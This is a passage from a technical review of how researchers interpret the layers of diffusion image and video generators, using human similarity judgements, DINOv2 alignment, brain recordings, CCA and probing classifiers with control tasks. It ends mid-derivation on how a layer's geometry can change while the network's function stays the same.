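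#### The effect of the prompt

Without a prompt, agreement with human judgements changed little until about 30% of the noise schedule, then fell as noise increased. When Linhardt and colleagues added the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name, the scores stayed fairly stable at all noise levels. At high noise, the bottleneck of version 2.1 and the blocks next to it exceeded their best scores without a prompt.

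The prompt already names the object, so this result may not mean that the network recognises objects through heavy noise. The text embeddings of the names, which use no information from the photographs, scored 44.3% for version 1.5 and 48.5% for the other two models. In version 2.1 and Turbo, the name alone therefore matches human judgements better than any layer does without a prompt. Captions from an automatic captioning model had nearly the same effect as the exact names. To test what the network extracts from an image, researchers should leave the prompt empty or use the same one for every image.

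#### Forty-five dimensions of human similarity

The odd-one-out score combines all the reasons people may have for grouping objects. To separate these reasons, Linhardt and colleagues used VICE, a model of the human choices that represents each photograph with 45 dimensions. Researchers named the dimensions afterwards by looking at the images that scored highly on each, so labels such as "red", "circular" and "string-related" are interpretations. Linhardt and colleagues then predicted each dimension from each block of version 2.1 using ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and measured R² with five-fold cross-validation.

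At 20% noise, red, green and yellow were easiest to read from shallower blocks. Most other dimensions peaked at the second up-sampling block, so they can't be ordered by where they peaked.

The result for colour also depends on the noise level. Above 50% noise, the bottleneck and its neighbouring blocks increasingly encoded colour, and the readout of green and yellow improved slightly up to 80% noise. The readout of most other concepts was stable up to about 40% noise and then deteriorated. A depth profile from a single noise level can therefore misrepresent where a network encodes colour.

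Average pooling probably doesn't explain the low agreement with people. Pooled activations from version 2.1 matched or outperformed unpooled ones in a comparison on a million triplets. The choice of reference is more likely to explain it, because people who compare photographs of single objects mostly judge what the objects are. *Elucidating the representation of images* (2025) clusters ImageNet photographs by their activations in a diffusion model that generates without labels or prompts. The clusters reflect general visual appearance, including fine detail and global structure, but only partially match object categories. A layer can therefore group images consistently and still score poorly against judgements of object type.

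### Another vision model as the reference

Human similarity judgements cover only a few thousand images. Yu and colleagues instead compared diffusion transformers with DINOv2, a vision model that learned from 142 million images without labels. Their main generator was SiT-XL/2, which has the same architecture as DiT-XL/2 but predicts a mixture of noise and image. They gave SiT noisy latents of 10,000 ImageNet photographs and gave DINOv2 the clean photographs. They then used CKNNA to measure how closely the two models' representations agreed.

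After 7 million training iterations, SiT agreed with DINOv2 more than MAE did but less than MoCo v3 did. MAE is a vision model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, while MoCo v3 learns to give similar features to different views of the same image. Larger SiT models and longer training both increased the agreement, but no SiT model reached MoCo v3's level. The results for DiT-XL/2 were similar.

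Yu and colleagues then made agreement with DINOv2 part of the training. Their method, REPA, passes each token at a chosen block through a small extra network called a projection head. Alongside the usual denoising objective, training rewards similarity between this network's output and DINOv2's features for the same patch of the clean image. They judged the generated pictures by FID, a distance between the statistics of real and generated images, where lower is better. After 400,000 iterations, SiT-XL/2 had an FID of 7.9 with REPA and 17.2 without it. Without REPA, the model took 7 million iterations to reach 8.3.

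The researchers also varied which block of the 24-block SiT-L/2 they aligned with DINOv2:

| Aligned block | ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe at that block | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 66.2% | 10.3 |
| 8 | 68.1% | 10.0 |
| 10 | 68.6% | 10.5 |
| 12 | 69.4% | 11.2 |
| 14 | 70.0% | 11.6 |
| 16 | 71.1% | 12.1 |

All six models generated better pictures than the version without REPA, which had an FID of 18.8. But from block 8 onwards, moving the alignment deeper made object categories easier to read and the pictures worse, so a block with more readable categories doesn't necessarily belong to a better generator. Yu and colleagues suggest that early alignment leaves the later blocks available to model fine detail.

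Razavi, Leng and Zheng (2026), in *Representation Conditioning for Generation*, measured CKNNA with DINOv2 at every layer of a model trained with REPA and at the output of its projection head. The head's output scored higher than any layer. Because the head computes its output from block 8 alone, it cannot contain anything about the image that block 8 lacks, so the higher score must come from a different arrangement of the same information. A layer with a low CKNNA may therefore contain everything needed to reproduce DINOv2's grouping.

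REPA normally discards the head after training. Razavi and colleagues kept it and fed its output to the later blocks as an additional token. During training, they used DINOv2's own features for this token instead. Compared with REPA, mean CKNNA in the later layers rose by 21.2%, even with the extra token excluded, and FID after 400,000 iterations fell from 7.8 to 3.25.

These experiments are strong evidence that DINOv2's features help a generator learn, but much weaker evidence about generators with ordinary training, because both methods change what the network learns. Razavi and colleagues also found that CKNNA and picture quality rose together across saved copies of a model, but longer training improves both, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

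### Whether another network's features are interpretable

DINOv2's features are unnamed, and nobody chose the properties they represent. Two photographs may be neighbours in its feature space because both show dogs, or because both show a brown object on grass. The main argument for using DINOv2 as a semantic reference is that a linear probe can predict object categories from its features very accurately, so neighbours often show the same kind of thing. Researchers still need labels to find out which properties account for a generator's agreement with DINOv2.

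One way to add labels would be to count how often the neighbours shared by the generator and DINOv2 match in category, dominant colour or distance from the viewer. If shared neighbours match in category much more often than neighbours found by only one model, category probably explains part of the agreement. The comparison should use pairs with similar colours and backgrounds, since these often correlate with category.

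The number of neighbours, k, also affects which concepts can influence the score. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs in each of 1,000 categories, so a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten per category. With k = 10, nearly all of an image's neighbours could come from its own category. With k = 100, many would have to come from other categories, so the score would depend more on how the models relate dogs to wolves or trucks to buses. Yu and colleagues chose k = 10 partly because earlier work had found better alignment with smaller k. Reporting scores for several values of k would show whether the models agree only on the closest matches.

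The number of images also affects how similar two models appear. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, analyse neighbour overlap, the average share of an image's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common. When k is fixed, at ten for example, overlap falls sharply as the set of images grows. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the ten nearest neighbours lying closer to the image in a larger set, which makes the score depend on finer distinctions. In their experiments on vision and language models, overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the set.

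Comparing models of different sizes by their best layers can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues show that the maximum CKA over layers expected by chance grows with the number of directions across which the layers spread their variance. Correcting for chance can remove or even reverse a trend with model size. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Comparing models at the same relative depth avoids taking a maximum, so it would be a useful check on claims that larger image generators agree more with DINOv2.

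### Video generators and captions

Captions are a more interpretable reference than DINOv2 because they describe a scene in words. *Gen4U* (King, Mahendran and colleagues, 2026) used captions to study two video generators, Google's Veo 3 and the open-weight Wan 2.2. Results for video may not apply to still images, because a video generator also has to represent motion.

The researchers added noise to 1,024 videos, ran each generator once per video, and averaged the activations over space and time. A language model, Gemma 2, turned the videos' captions into vectors. They then measured neighbour overlap with k = 10, where chance is about 1%. Every video had the same generic prompt, such as "A video of a scene", so the prompts could not reveal the captions.

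Agreement with the captions was highest at about 60% noise for both generators, but at different depths. Wan 2.2 peaked about a quarter of the way through the network, whereas Veo 3 peaked early and late, with a dip in the middle. Veo 3 scored consistently higher, which King and colleagues interpret as a sign that stronger generators have richer representations. Two models are little evidence for a trend, especially as these two differ in their prediction targets. Both had also learned to generate videos from text, which may explain some of the agreement with captions.

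The same generic prompt and fixed weights served for several practical tests of Veo 3:

- **Recognising actions.** A small attention-based network on top of one layer identified 72.6% of actions in the Something-Something V2 dataset. V-JEPA, a model built for understanding video, reached 72.2%, and the older video generator V-WALT reached 59.7%.
- **Estimating distance.** The average relative error was 0.075, compared with 0.084 for the previous best result from a video model with fixed weights.
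- **Describing photographs.** On the COCO dataset, Veo 3's activations gave a CIDEr score, a measure of similarity to human captions, of 54.9. SigLIP, a model trained on images and text, reached 118.5.

The caption score rose to 102.0 when King and colleagues doubled the resolution and trained the captioning network on several noise levels. They note that COCO photographs contain many small objects, which good captions often mention.

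A linear classifier on activations averaged over positions worked best at about 60% noise, where caption agreement also peaked, but a classifier that could weight positions differently worked best at about 30%. King and colleagues suggest that at lower noise the relevant information is spread across different places in the video. The peak at 60% may therefore be partly a result of averaging.

### Brain recordings

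Neuroscientists compare vision models with functional MRI recordings, which measure activity in small volumes of the brain called voxels. They fit an encoding model that predicts each voxel's response to an image from a layer's activations, then test it on other images. If one layer predicts a brain region better than another layer, its activations contain more linearly readable information about that region's responses. As with a probe, a layer can predict responses well even if the distances between its activations for different images don't match the distances between the brain's responses to them.

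In *High-resolution image reconstruction with latent diffusion models from human brain activity*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2022) used Stable Diffusion to reconstruct pictures that people had seen, and related parts of the U-Net to different brain regions. According to the supplement to the 2023 version, they used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps and recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset.

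*Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) summarises their findings about layers. The bottleneck matched the visual cortex best at the noisiest step. As denoising continued, the bottleneck became the better match for higher-order regions, and the first layer for lower-order visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges. Deeper layers of object-recognition networks similarly match higher-order regions.

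The pattern is less consistent across other networks. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) finds that the layers of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, follow the order of the visual brain, while those of some models trained for classification or segmentation do not. Many models also lose this order as they get larger. According to the study's supplement, Stable Diffusion's late denoising steps match early visual regions better, while its middle-to-late steps match later regions better.

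Sun, Li and Moens (2023), in *Decoding Realistic Images from Brain Activity with Contrastive Self-supervision and Latent Diffusion*, used regression to predict U-Net activations from brain activity. They sampled three layers from each half of the U-Net at four points in a 250-step generation. The regression weighted similar brain regions for all three layers in the contracting half, but in the expanding half the regions changed with depth. This is fairly weak evidence about the layers because the study maps regression weights instead of reporting how accurately brain activity predicted each layer. The generator also received features computed from the same brain recordings, so its activations would be related to those recordings even if its layers did not resemble the visual cortex.

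Brain recordings are only partly interpretable as a reference. Some regions are known to respond most strongly to one kind of image, as the parahippocampal place area does to scenes, but a layer's match with a large region of visual cortex could reflect many properties at once. The match may also depend on the range of images used. In *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) found serious limits to how well recent reconstruction methods based on the Natural Scenes Dataset and text-to-image models generalise. Their criticism concerns reconstruction, but it is also a reason to repeat layer comparisons with other images.

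The recent paper *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* extends the comparison to video. The model it studies matches mainly lower-order visual cortex when reconstructing video it has observed, and mainly higher-order regions when generating future video.

### How a CCA test could work

No published study appears to have used CCA to compare an image generator's layers with a concept reference. The closest is the regression by Linhardt and colleagues, since CCA is equivalent to linear regression when the concept is a single number. CCA would also let researchers treat several related numbers, such as the sine and cosine of a hue, as one concept.

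Such a test could follow an example from speech research. In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (2021), Pasad, Chou and Livescu used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to compare the layers of the speech model wav2vec 2.0 with several references, including acoustic features of the input and vectors that represent word meanings. Similarity to the acoustic features fell with depth, then rose again in the deepest layers. Comparing the layers only with word meanings would not have revealed this rise.

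A comparable test of DiT-XL/2 could use 10,000 photographs labelled for hue, object category and distance from the viewer. Researchers would add the same amount of noise to each latent, run the network once with its category input left blank, and average the tokens after each block. This gives one table for each of the 28 blocks, with 10,000 rows and 1,152 columns. They would run CCA separately for each concept, using two label columns for hue, one for distance and one for each object category. A coarse version of the latent could serve as the low-level reference, as the acoustic features did in the speech study.

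Researchers could fit the weights on 6,000 photographs, choose the penalty strength on another 2,000, and compute the final correlations on the remaining 2,000. Separate test images are especially important in a U-Net because the number of channels changes with depth. If researchers fitted and scored an unrelated concept on the same 10,000 photographs, the expected R² would be about 0.03 at the outermost stages, which have 320 channels, and 0.13 at the bottleneck, which has 1,280. R² would therefore peak at the bottleneck by chance alone.

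The latent and a network with random weights could again serve as controls. Researchers could also analyse what each block adds to the residual stream to locate where a concept arises. They should state in advance the order in which they expect concepts to arise, because images have no agreed sequence of levels like the one from sounds to words to meanings in speech. Computing CKA on the same tables would show whether each concept also organises the layers where it is easiest to read.

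## Probing classifiers: what can be read out of a layer

Researchers fit a probe's weights on one set of images and score them on another, as in the CCA test outlined above. A high score may reflect the probe, or the number of channels available to it, more than anything the generator has learned, so its interpretation depends heavily on the controls.

### Training and scoring a probe

The generator's weights stay fixed. Researchers record the activations x at one layer and one denoising step, pair each with a label y, and train a small model to predict the label. For a numerical concept, such as average distance from the viewer, the model is usually a weighted sum:

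ŷ = w · x + b

Ridge regression chooses w and b to minimise

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the penalty on large weights. For categories, the probe computes one score per category, Wx + b, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training then raises the probability of the correct category. A probe for the 1,000 ImageNet categories on the pooled tokens of DiT-XL/2 has about 1.15 million adjustable numbers (1,152 × 1,000 weights plus 1,000 constants). Each layer and denoising step gets its own probe.

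Test images shouldn't be near-copies of the training images. In *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025) generated 50 pictures for each of 1,000 nouns and kept all the pictures of each noun in the same data split. Otherwise, a probe trained on 49 pictures of bears could identify the fiftieth as a bear and output the label it had memorised.

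### Why a good score can mislead

Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. An ordinary image classifier recognises objects from raw pixels, but few people would conclude that pixels encode object categories in an accessible form, because the classifier has to compute the categories itself.

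A layer's width also matters, as it does for CCA. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on vision and language models, though not on image generators. They tested eight places inside each transformer block. Across 270 combinations of vision model and dataset, the best place to probe was inside the MLP, just after its nonlinear function, 64.8% of the time. The block's final output, which researchers usually probe, was best only 5.9% of the time.

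The activations inside the MLP generally have more dimensions than the block's output. The values just before the nonlinear function have just as many dimensions, but they are a linear function of a narrower layer, so they give a linear probe no new directions. The result therefore doesn't show whether the best-performing activations encode categories more clearly or just give the probe more directions to use.

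### Controls for probes

**Randomised networks.** Researchers can train the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. The probe's score there indicates what it can achieve without anything the original network learned. This baseline can be high, because random layers can scramble their input without destroying the information in it. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments on language, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy from an untrained network, compared with 97.2% from the first layer of the trained language model ELMo and 96.6% from the second. On accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

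**Control tasks.** Hewitt and Liang also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and used that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They define a probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could have got much of its accuracy by memorising words.

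Ranking ELMo's first and second layers by selectivity instead of accuracy also reversed their order. Selectivity was 31.4 for the second layer, 26.0 for the first and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe guesses the part of speech from word identity, which is easier to read from the first layer. A plot of probe accuracy by layer could peak too early for the same reason.

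An equivalent test for images could randomly label each ImageNet category "indoor" or "outdoor" and score the probe on new photographs from the same categories. All photographs in a category need to share a label. If each had its own random label, no probe could beat chance on new photographs, and the control would only measure how well the probe memorises its training set. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes control tasks more loosely, as random labels assigned to inputs.

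Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models, shuffles the real labels among activations at the same text position, so the control probe can use position but not the content of a particular example. In images, the lower edge usually shows something near the viewer, so a distance probe could also use position. Shuffling distance labels between images while keeping each label at its grid position would show how much of the probe's success comes from this typical layout.

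Control tasks face two main objections. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a randomised model, so control accuracy depends on both the representation and the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike the real task. In real text, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. A difference in selectivity between two layers may therefore reflect how easily a probe can memorise labels from each layer, rather than how well each layer encodes the concept.

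**Limits on capacity.** Hewitt and Liang reduced the hidden layer of their more flexible probe from 1,000 units to 10. Selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to limit probes' capacity, didn't reliably help. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This number includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that memorises many arbitrary labels scores badly even if its size isn't tuned.

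A linear probe can miss a concept that a layer encodes nonlinearly. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) studies a decline in how well probes can recover the prompt from the layers of text-to-image transformers. It also uses three-layer and five-layer probes, as well as small transformer decoders, to check whether the layers lose the prompt information or only rearrange it.

Probing a network's input shows how much of a concept was readable from the start. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion transformers that generate DINOv2 features instead of pixels. Near the end of these networks, with 50% noise in the input, linear probes identified the ImageNet category 80% to 81% of the time. A linear probe on the noisy features before they entered the network scored 80.5%, so the later result doesn't show that the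 network made the category easier to read.

### Distance and foreground objects in Stable Diffusion

Chen and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion represents distance from the viewer and the division between a foreground object and its background. They generated 1,000 images with version 1.4, each from a different prompt and starting noise, using 15 denoising steps. To label the images, they used two ready-made vision models, TRACER to outline the most eye-catching object and MiDaS to estimate relative distance at every pixel.

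The researchers then removed sexually explicit and violent images, visibly corrupted ones (about 10%), images without a sense of space, such as black-and-white comic art, and images in which TRACER found no object. They split the remaining 617 images into 246 for training and 371 for testing.

They trained linear probes for both concepts at 16 self-attention layers (which let each position draw on all the others) and all 15 steps, 480 probes in total. Each probe applies the same weights at every position, so on a 16×16 grid with 1,280 channels, a distance probe has only 1,280 weights, while the training images provide 62,976 positions. Neighbouring positions are far from independent, but such a probe can still memorise much less than one with separate weights for every position.

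For foreground objects, the researchers scored predictions with the Dice coefficient. If A is the predicted region and B is the labelled one,

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. For distance, they used the root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Activations | Denoising step | Foreground (Dice) | Distance (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
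| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Randomised copy, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

A Dice score of 0.30 is an easy baseline to beat. Marking the entire picture as foreground would score 2f/(1 + f), where f is the share of the picture that the object fills, or 0.5 for an object that fills a third of it. The trained network's score of 0.85 clearly beats this stricter baseline too, since the object would have to fill about 74% of the picture for marking everything as foreground to score as high. For distance, a useful extra baseline would be the average distance map of the training images.

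By the last step, a probe can find the foreground object fairly well from the autoencoder's own activations, so reading it from the U-Net is only weak evidence that the U-Net computed it. Distance remains hard to read from the autoencoder even then, so reading it from the U-Net is stronger evidence that the U-Net represents something beyond what is easily readable from the latent. Chen and colleagues also found weaker results in the U-Net's convolutional layers. Their explanation is that estimating distance requires context from the whole picture, which self-attention provides and small convolutional filters do not.

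#### Early emergence

The probes improved quickly over the first five denoising steps and then levelled off. At the second step, a probe could already outline the foreground object, although the decoded image still looked like noise to a person and TRACER could not detect anything in it. MiDaS failed on the partly denoised images until step 11.

The labels come from the finished picture, so an early probe predicts a layout that is not yet visible. However, the U-Net learned from noisy images, while TRACER and MiDaS are built for clean ones, so their failure doesn't show that the noisy latent lacks information about the layout. A model trained to estimate distance from noisy latents would be a fairer comparison.

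*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some internal activations reveal object layout and composition while the latent is still noisy. Its method attaches small vision encoders to selected blocks to predict the quality of the finished picture early, for example after 20% of the steps.

#### Moving an object by editing activations

To test whether Stable Diffusion uses these representations, Chen and colleagues edited them during generation while keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. They made five randomly shifted copies of the outline of each test image's foreground object, each moved 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, for a total of 1,855 target outlines. During the first five steps, they adjusted the activations in the self-attention layers of the U-Net's expanding half until the frozen probes' predictions matched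 the shifted outline. They then let the generation finish.

The median Dice score between the target outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the object in the original picture (the null baseline). For distance, the researchers shifted the whole distance map and edited every self-attention layer during the first three steps. The median error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the null baseline. In a few handmade examples, they added a second object to the distance map. A corresponding object appeared in the picture and moved further away when they increased its distance in the map.

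This is fairly strong evidence that the model uses the information, because an arbitrary disturbance is unlikely to move an object to a chosen place. The null baseline doesn't test that assumption directly, since it includes no random edit of equal size. Edits late in denoising could not effectively move objects, even though the probes were most accurate then. A probe can therefore still read a concept when changing it has little effect on the picture.

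#### Machine-made labels

Random errors in the labels from TRACER and MiDaS make a probe look worse than it is. Systematic errors are a bigger problem because a probe can learn them, and a high score then shows agreement with MiDaS but not necessarily with the geometry a person would see. The filtering also limits the results to pictures with a clear foreground object.

The interventions have the same problem, because TRACER and MiDaS also measured their effects. If TRACER relied heavily on sharp focus, the probe would learn to find sharp regions, the edit would move the sharpness, and TRACER would then detect the object in a new place. This can't be the whole explanation, because the published examples show recognisable objects in new places. Measuring the edited pictures with a different model would be a simple check. To check the probes alone, researchers could add noise to photographs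 for which a sensor had measured the distances.

### Human ratings and the text encoder

Braunstein and colleagues used human labels instead. People had rated the 1,000 nouns from 1 to 5 on 229 attributes, such as whether the thing is dangerous or lightweight. The researchers used each noun as a prompt for Stable Diffusion and trained ridge regressions to predict the ratings. They probed the layers of CLIP's text encoder, which processes the prompt, and the U-Net's bottleneck and output at each of 50 denoising steps.

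Braunstein and colleagues compared each probe's error with its error on 2,500 random reorderings of the ratings. For the final latent, 99.74% of the probes beat chance at the 5% level. But the average error was lowest at the output of the text encoder, before the U-Net. Within the U-Net, the error was always lower at the bottleneck than at the output. They conclude that the human-like meaning comes from CLIP and that the diffusion process acts as a visual decoder.

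However, the comparison favours the text encoder because the ratings describe nouns, not pictures. Every picture of an apple has the same redness rating, even if the apple is green, so real differences between pictures count as errors for the U-Net's probes. It is safer to conclude that these ratings can be read from the prompt, and that finding them in the U-Net is not evidence that the U-Net computed them. This objection applies less to Chen and colleagues' results, since prompts rarely specify where each object is.

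Some probes failed because their labels barely varied. Nearly all nouns have the same rating for "does it have feathers?", so a regression can do well by always predicting that value, and its result may not pass a significance test. A failed probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the layer lacks the information.

### Object categories from block to block

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram added noise to photographs from several datasets, ran different generators on them with an empty prompt, and trained a classifier on each layer's activations. The accuracies below are for recognising cat and dog breeds in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, at noise levels 25 and 200 on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise.

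| Model | Layer | Noise level 25 | Noise level 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Second up-sampling block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Bottleneck | 56.8% | 56.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Second up-sampling block | 84.7% | 81.8% |
| DiT | Block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| DiT | Block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

Linhardt and colleagues also found the best agreement with human judgements at the second up-sampling block. Accuracy fell sharply at the next block, which Kim and colleagues suggest may be more specialised for reconstructing the image. Where accuracy peaks depends partly on the task. On Caltech-101, whose categories are as different as elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck's accuracy came much closer to that of the best block, and moderate noise helped. An analysis of sparse features in the same layers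 gave similar results.

These scores are weaker evidence of linear readability than the word "probe" might suggest. The classifier has four convolutional layers and about 40 million parameters, and the main results include no comparison with a randomised network, so it is unclear how much of the 88.6% the classifier could achieve by itself. Differences between layers are better evidence because every layer gets the same type of classifier, but the second up-sampling block has a finer grid than the bottleneck, so it gives the classifier more values to work with.

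Other studies broadly support the importance of middle layers and low noise for fine distinctions. *A-SelecT* (2026) trained a separate classifier on each of the 24 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and found that a middle block was best for recognising flower species. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026) used linear probes to identify marine plankton. Accuracy peaked at a low noise level, around 25, and dropped sharply as noise increased.

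#### The effect of the prediction target

Liang and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison between blocks. They trained 12-block transformers with the same architecture directly on pixels, one to predict the clean image and another to predict the velocity, which is the clean image minus the noise. They then trained a linear probe for the 1,000 ImageNet categories after each of the first 11 blocks, using all 1.28 million training images and leaving the category input blank. Every block has 768 channels, so differences in width can't explain differences between the probes.

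With 50% noise, the probe after block 11 reached 27.5% accuracy in the model that predicts the clean image and 4.6% in the model that predicts velocity. The highest scores at any depth were 35.1% and 6.8%, respectively. Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to the velocity model having to carry the noise through to its output, which forces its later blocks to work with noisy representations. A model that predicts the clean image can discard the noise early.

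The velocity model also generated poor images, with an FID of 139.8 compared with 10.2, so the contrast is partly between a working model and a broken one. The researchers therefore tested a velocity model with 16 parallel residual streams, each responsible for a small part of an image patch. Its FID was 8.1 and its probe accuracy after block 11 was 27.8%. This suggests that predicting velocity makes categories unreadable only if the architecture lacks enough room to carry the noise.

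A drop in performance in the later blocks can also depend on whether the readout involves training. Meng and colleagues matched corresponding parts of objects in different photographs by comparing their activations directly, without any training. Performance rose with depth and then fell. Adding one trained linear layer improved the results throughout, but most in the later blocks. Much of the information was therefore still there, in a form that direct comparison missed. RSA also compares activations directly, so it could miss this information too.

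### RSA, CCA and probes compared

In the table, RSA uses Euclidean distances, CCA has no regularisation, and the linear probe is scored on new images. For a single concept, CCA and a linear probe differ mainly because of the regularisation penalty and the choice of test images.

| | RSA | CCA | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Question answered** | Do images that are similar in the reference also have similar activations? | Does some weighted sum of channels correlate with some weighted sum of reference variables? | Can a linear model predict the concept for new images? |
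| **Labels needed** | A dissimilarity for every pair of images, from labels, human judgements or another model | One or more values per image | One label per image, or per position for maps |
| **Sensitivity to variance** | High: directions with large variance dominate | None, unless researchers first discard minor components | Low without a penalty; a penalty favours directions with large variance |
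| **Typical false positive** | The layer follows a correlated property, such as indoor versus outdoor instead of distance | Many channels fit a few images by chance | The concept was already readable from the input or prompt, or the probe uses a shortcut such as position |
| **Typical false negative** | The layer encodes the concept in a direction with little variance | The encoding is nonlinear, or the concept lies in a discarded component | The encoding is nonlinear, or there are too few or too uniform labels |

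## When similarity scores and probes disagree

A probe can decode a concept accurately from a layer whose RSA score for that concept is close to zero. In an image generator, it is hard to tell which result better reflects how the network works, because nobody knows exactly what it computes. Researchers have therefore tested both measures on small networks that compute known functions. In several of these tests, similarity scores missed features that the network clearly used.

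### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network to compute two outputs from lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first was the value of a single input, which is easy. The second was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of the four changes the answer. The remaining inputs were noise. After training, the network got both outputs right on all new lists.

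The researchers then measured how much of the last hidden layer's variance each feature explained. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of a probe:

share explained = 1 − Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − W·fᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation for list i, with the mean subtracted, and fᵢ is the value of the feature. In the follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A linear probe could decode both perfectly, since the network's final layer is linear and already does so.

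The hard feature can play a large role despite its small share. Lampinen and colleagues computed the difference between the activations predicted with a feature present and with it absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every list without changing its other answer. Reversing the answer took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one. But when the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, accuracy on the hard feature fell to chance, and it recovered only when they kept at least four.

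The imbalance has at least two causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one, each with different intermediate results, so its variance is spread over several patterns. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in that feature's four inputs.

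The features that are easiest to learn don't always explain the most variance. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image classifiers to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Colour explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. In ResNets, which have residual connections, shape explained the most, even though these networks learned colour faster. When each picture contained three objects, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in both kinds of network. Diffusion models also have residual connections, so it isn't safe to assume that colour explains the most variance in their layers.

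### Why two networks with the same function can look different

Lampinen and colleagues also used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only simple linear features. The results were similar with Euclidean and cosine distances.

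Part of the explanation is that similarity measures such as CKA weight each shared direction by the product of its variances in the two networks. If both networks encode the easy feature with 50% of their variance and the hard feature with 5%, the easy feature contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the hard one 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so a tenfold difference in variance becomes a hundredfold difference in weight. This is why a network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

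The rest of the explanation is that each network computes the hard feature in its own way. Suppose the distances in each "hard" network combine a part that reflects the values of individual inputs, as in the linear network, with a part that depends on that network's own intermediate steps. If each hard network correlates at 0.6 with the linear one, and their other parts are unrelated, the two hard networks correlate with each other at only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Their common answer raises this correlation only slightly because it accounts for so little variance.

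This also complicates the use of noise ceilings. Researchers often estimate this ceiling, the highest score a model could reach, from how well different people's data, or different brains, predict one another. In the example, the ceiling for hard networks would be 0.36, and the linear network would exceed it even though it cannot compute the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues show a real case in which networks trained on several easy features matched networks trained on several hard features better than the hard-feature networks matched one another. A layer that reaches the ceiling for human similarity judgements may therefore still lack something people use.

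### When geometry follows function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out mathematically how far a layer's geometry can change while the network's function stays the same. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. The hidden activation is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁ = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)

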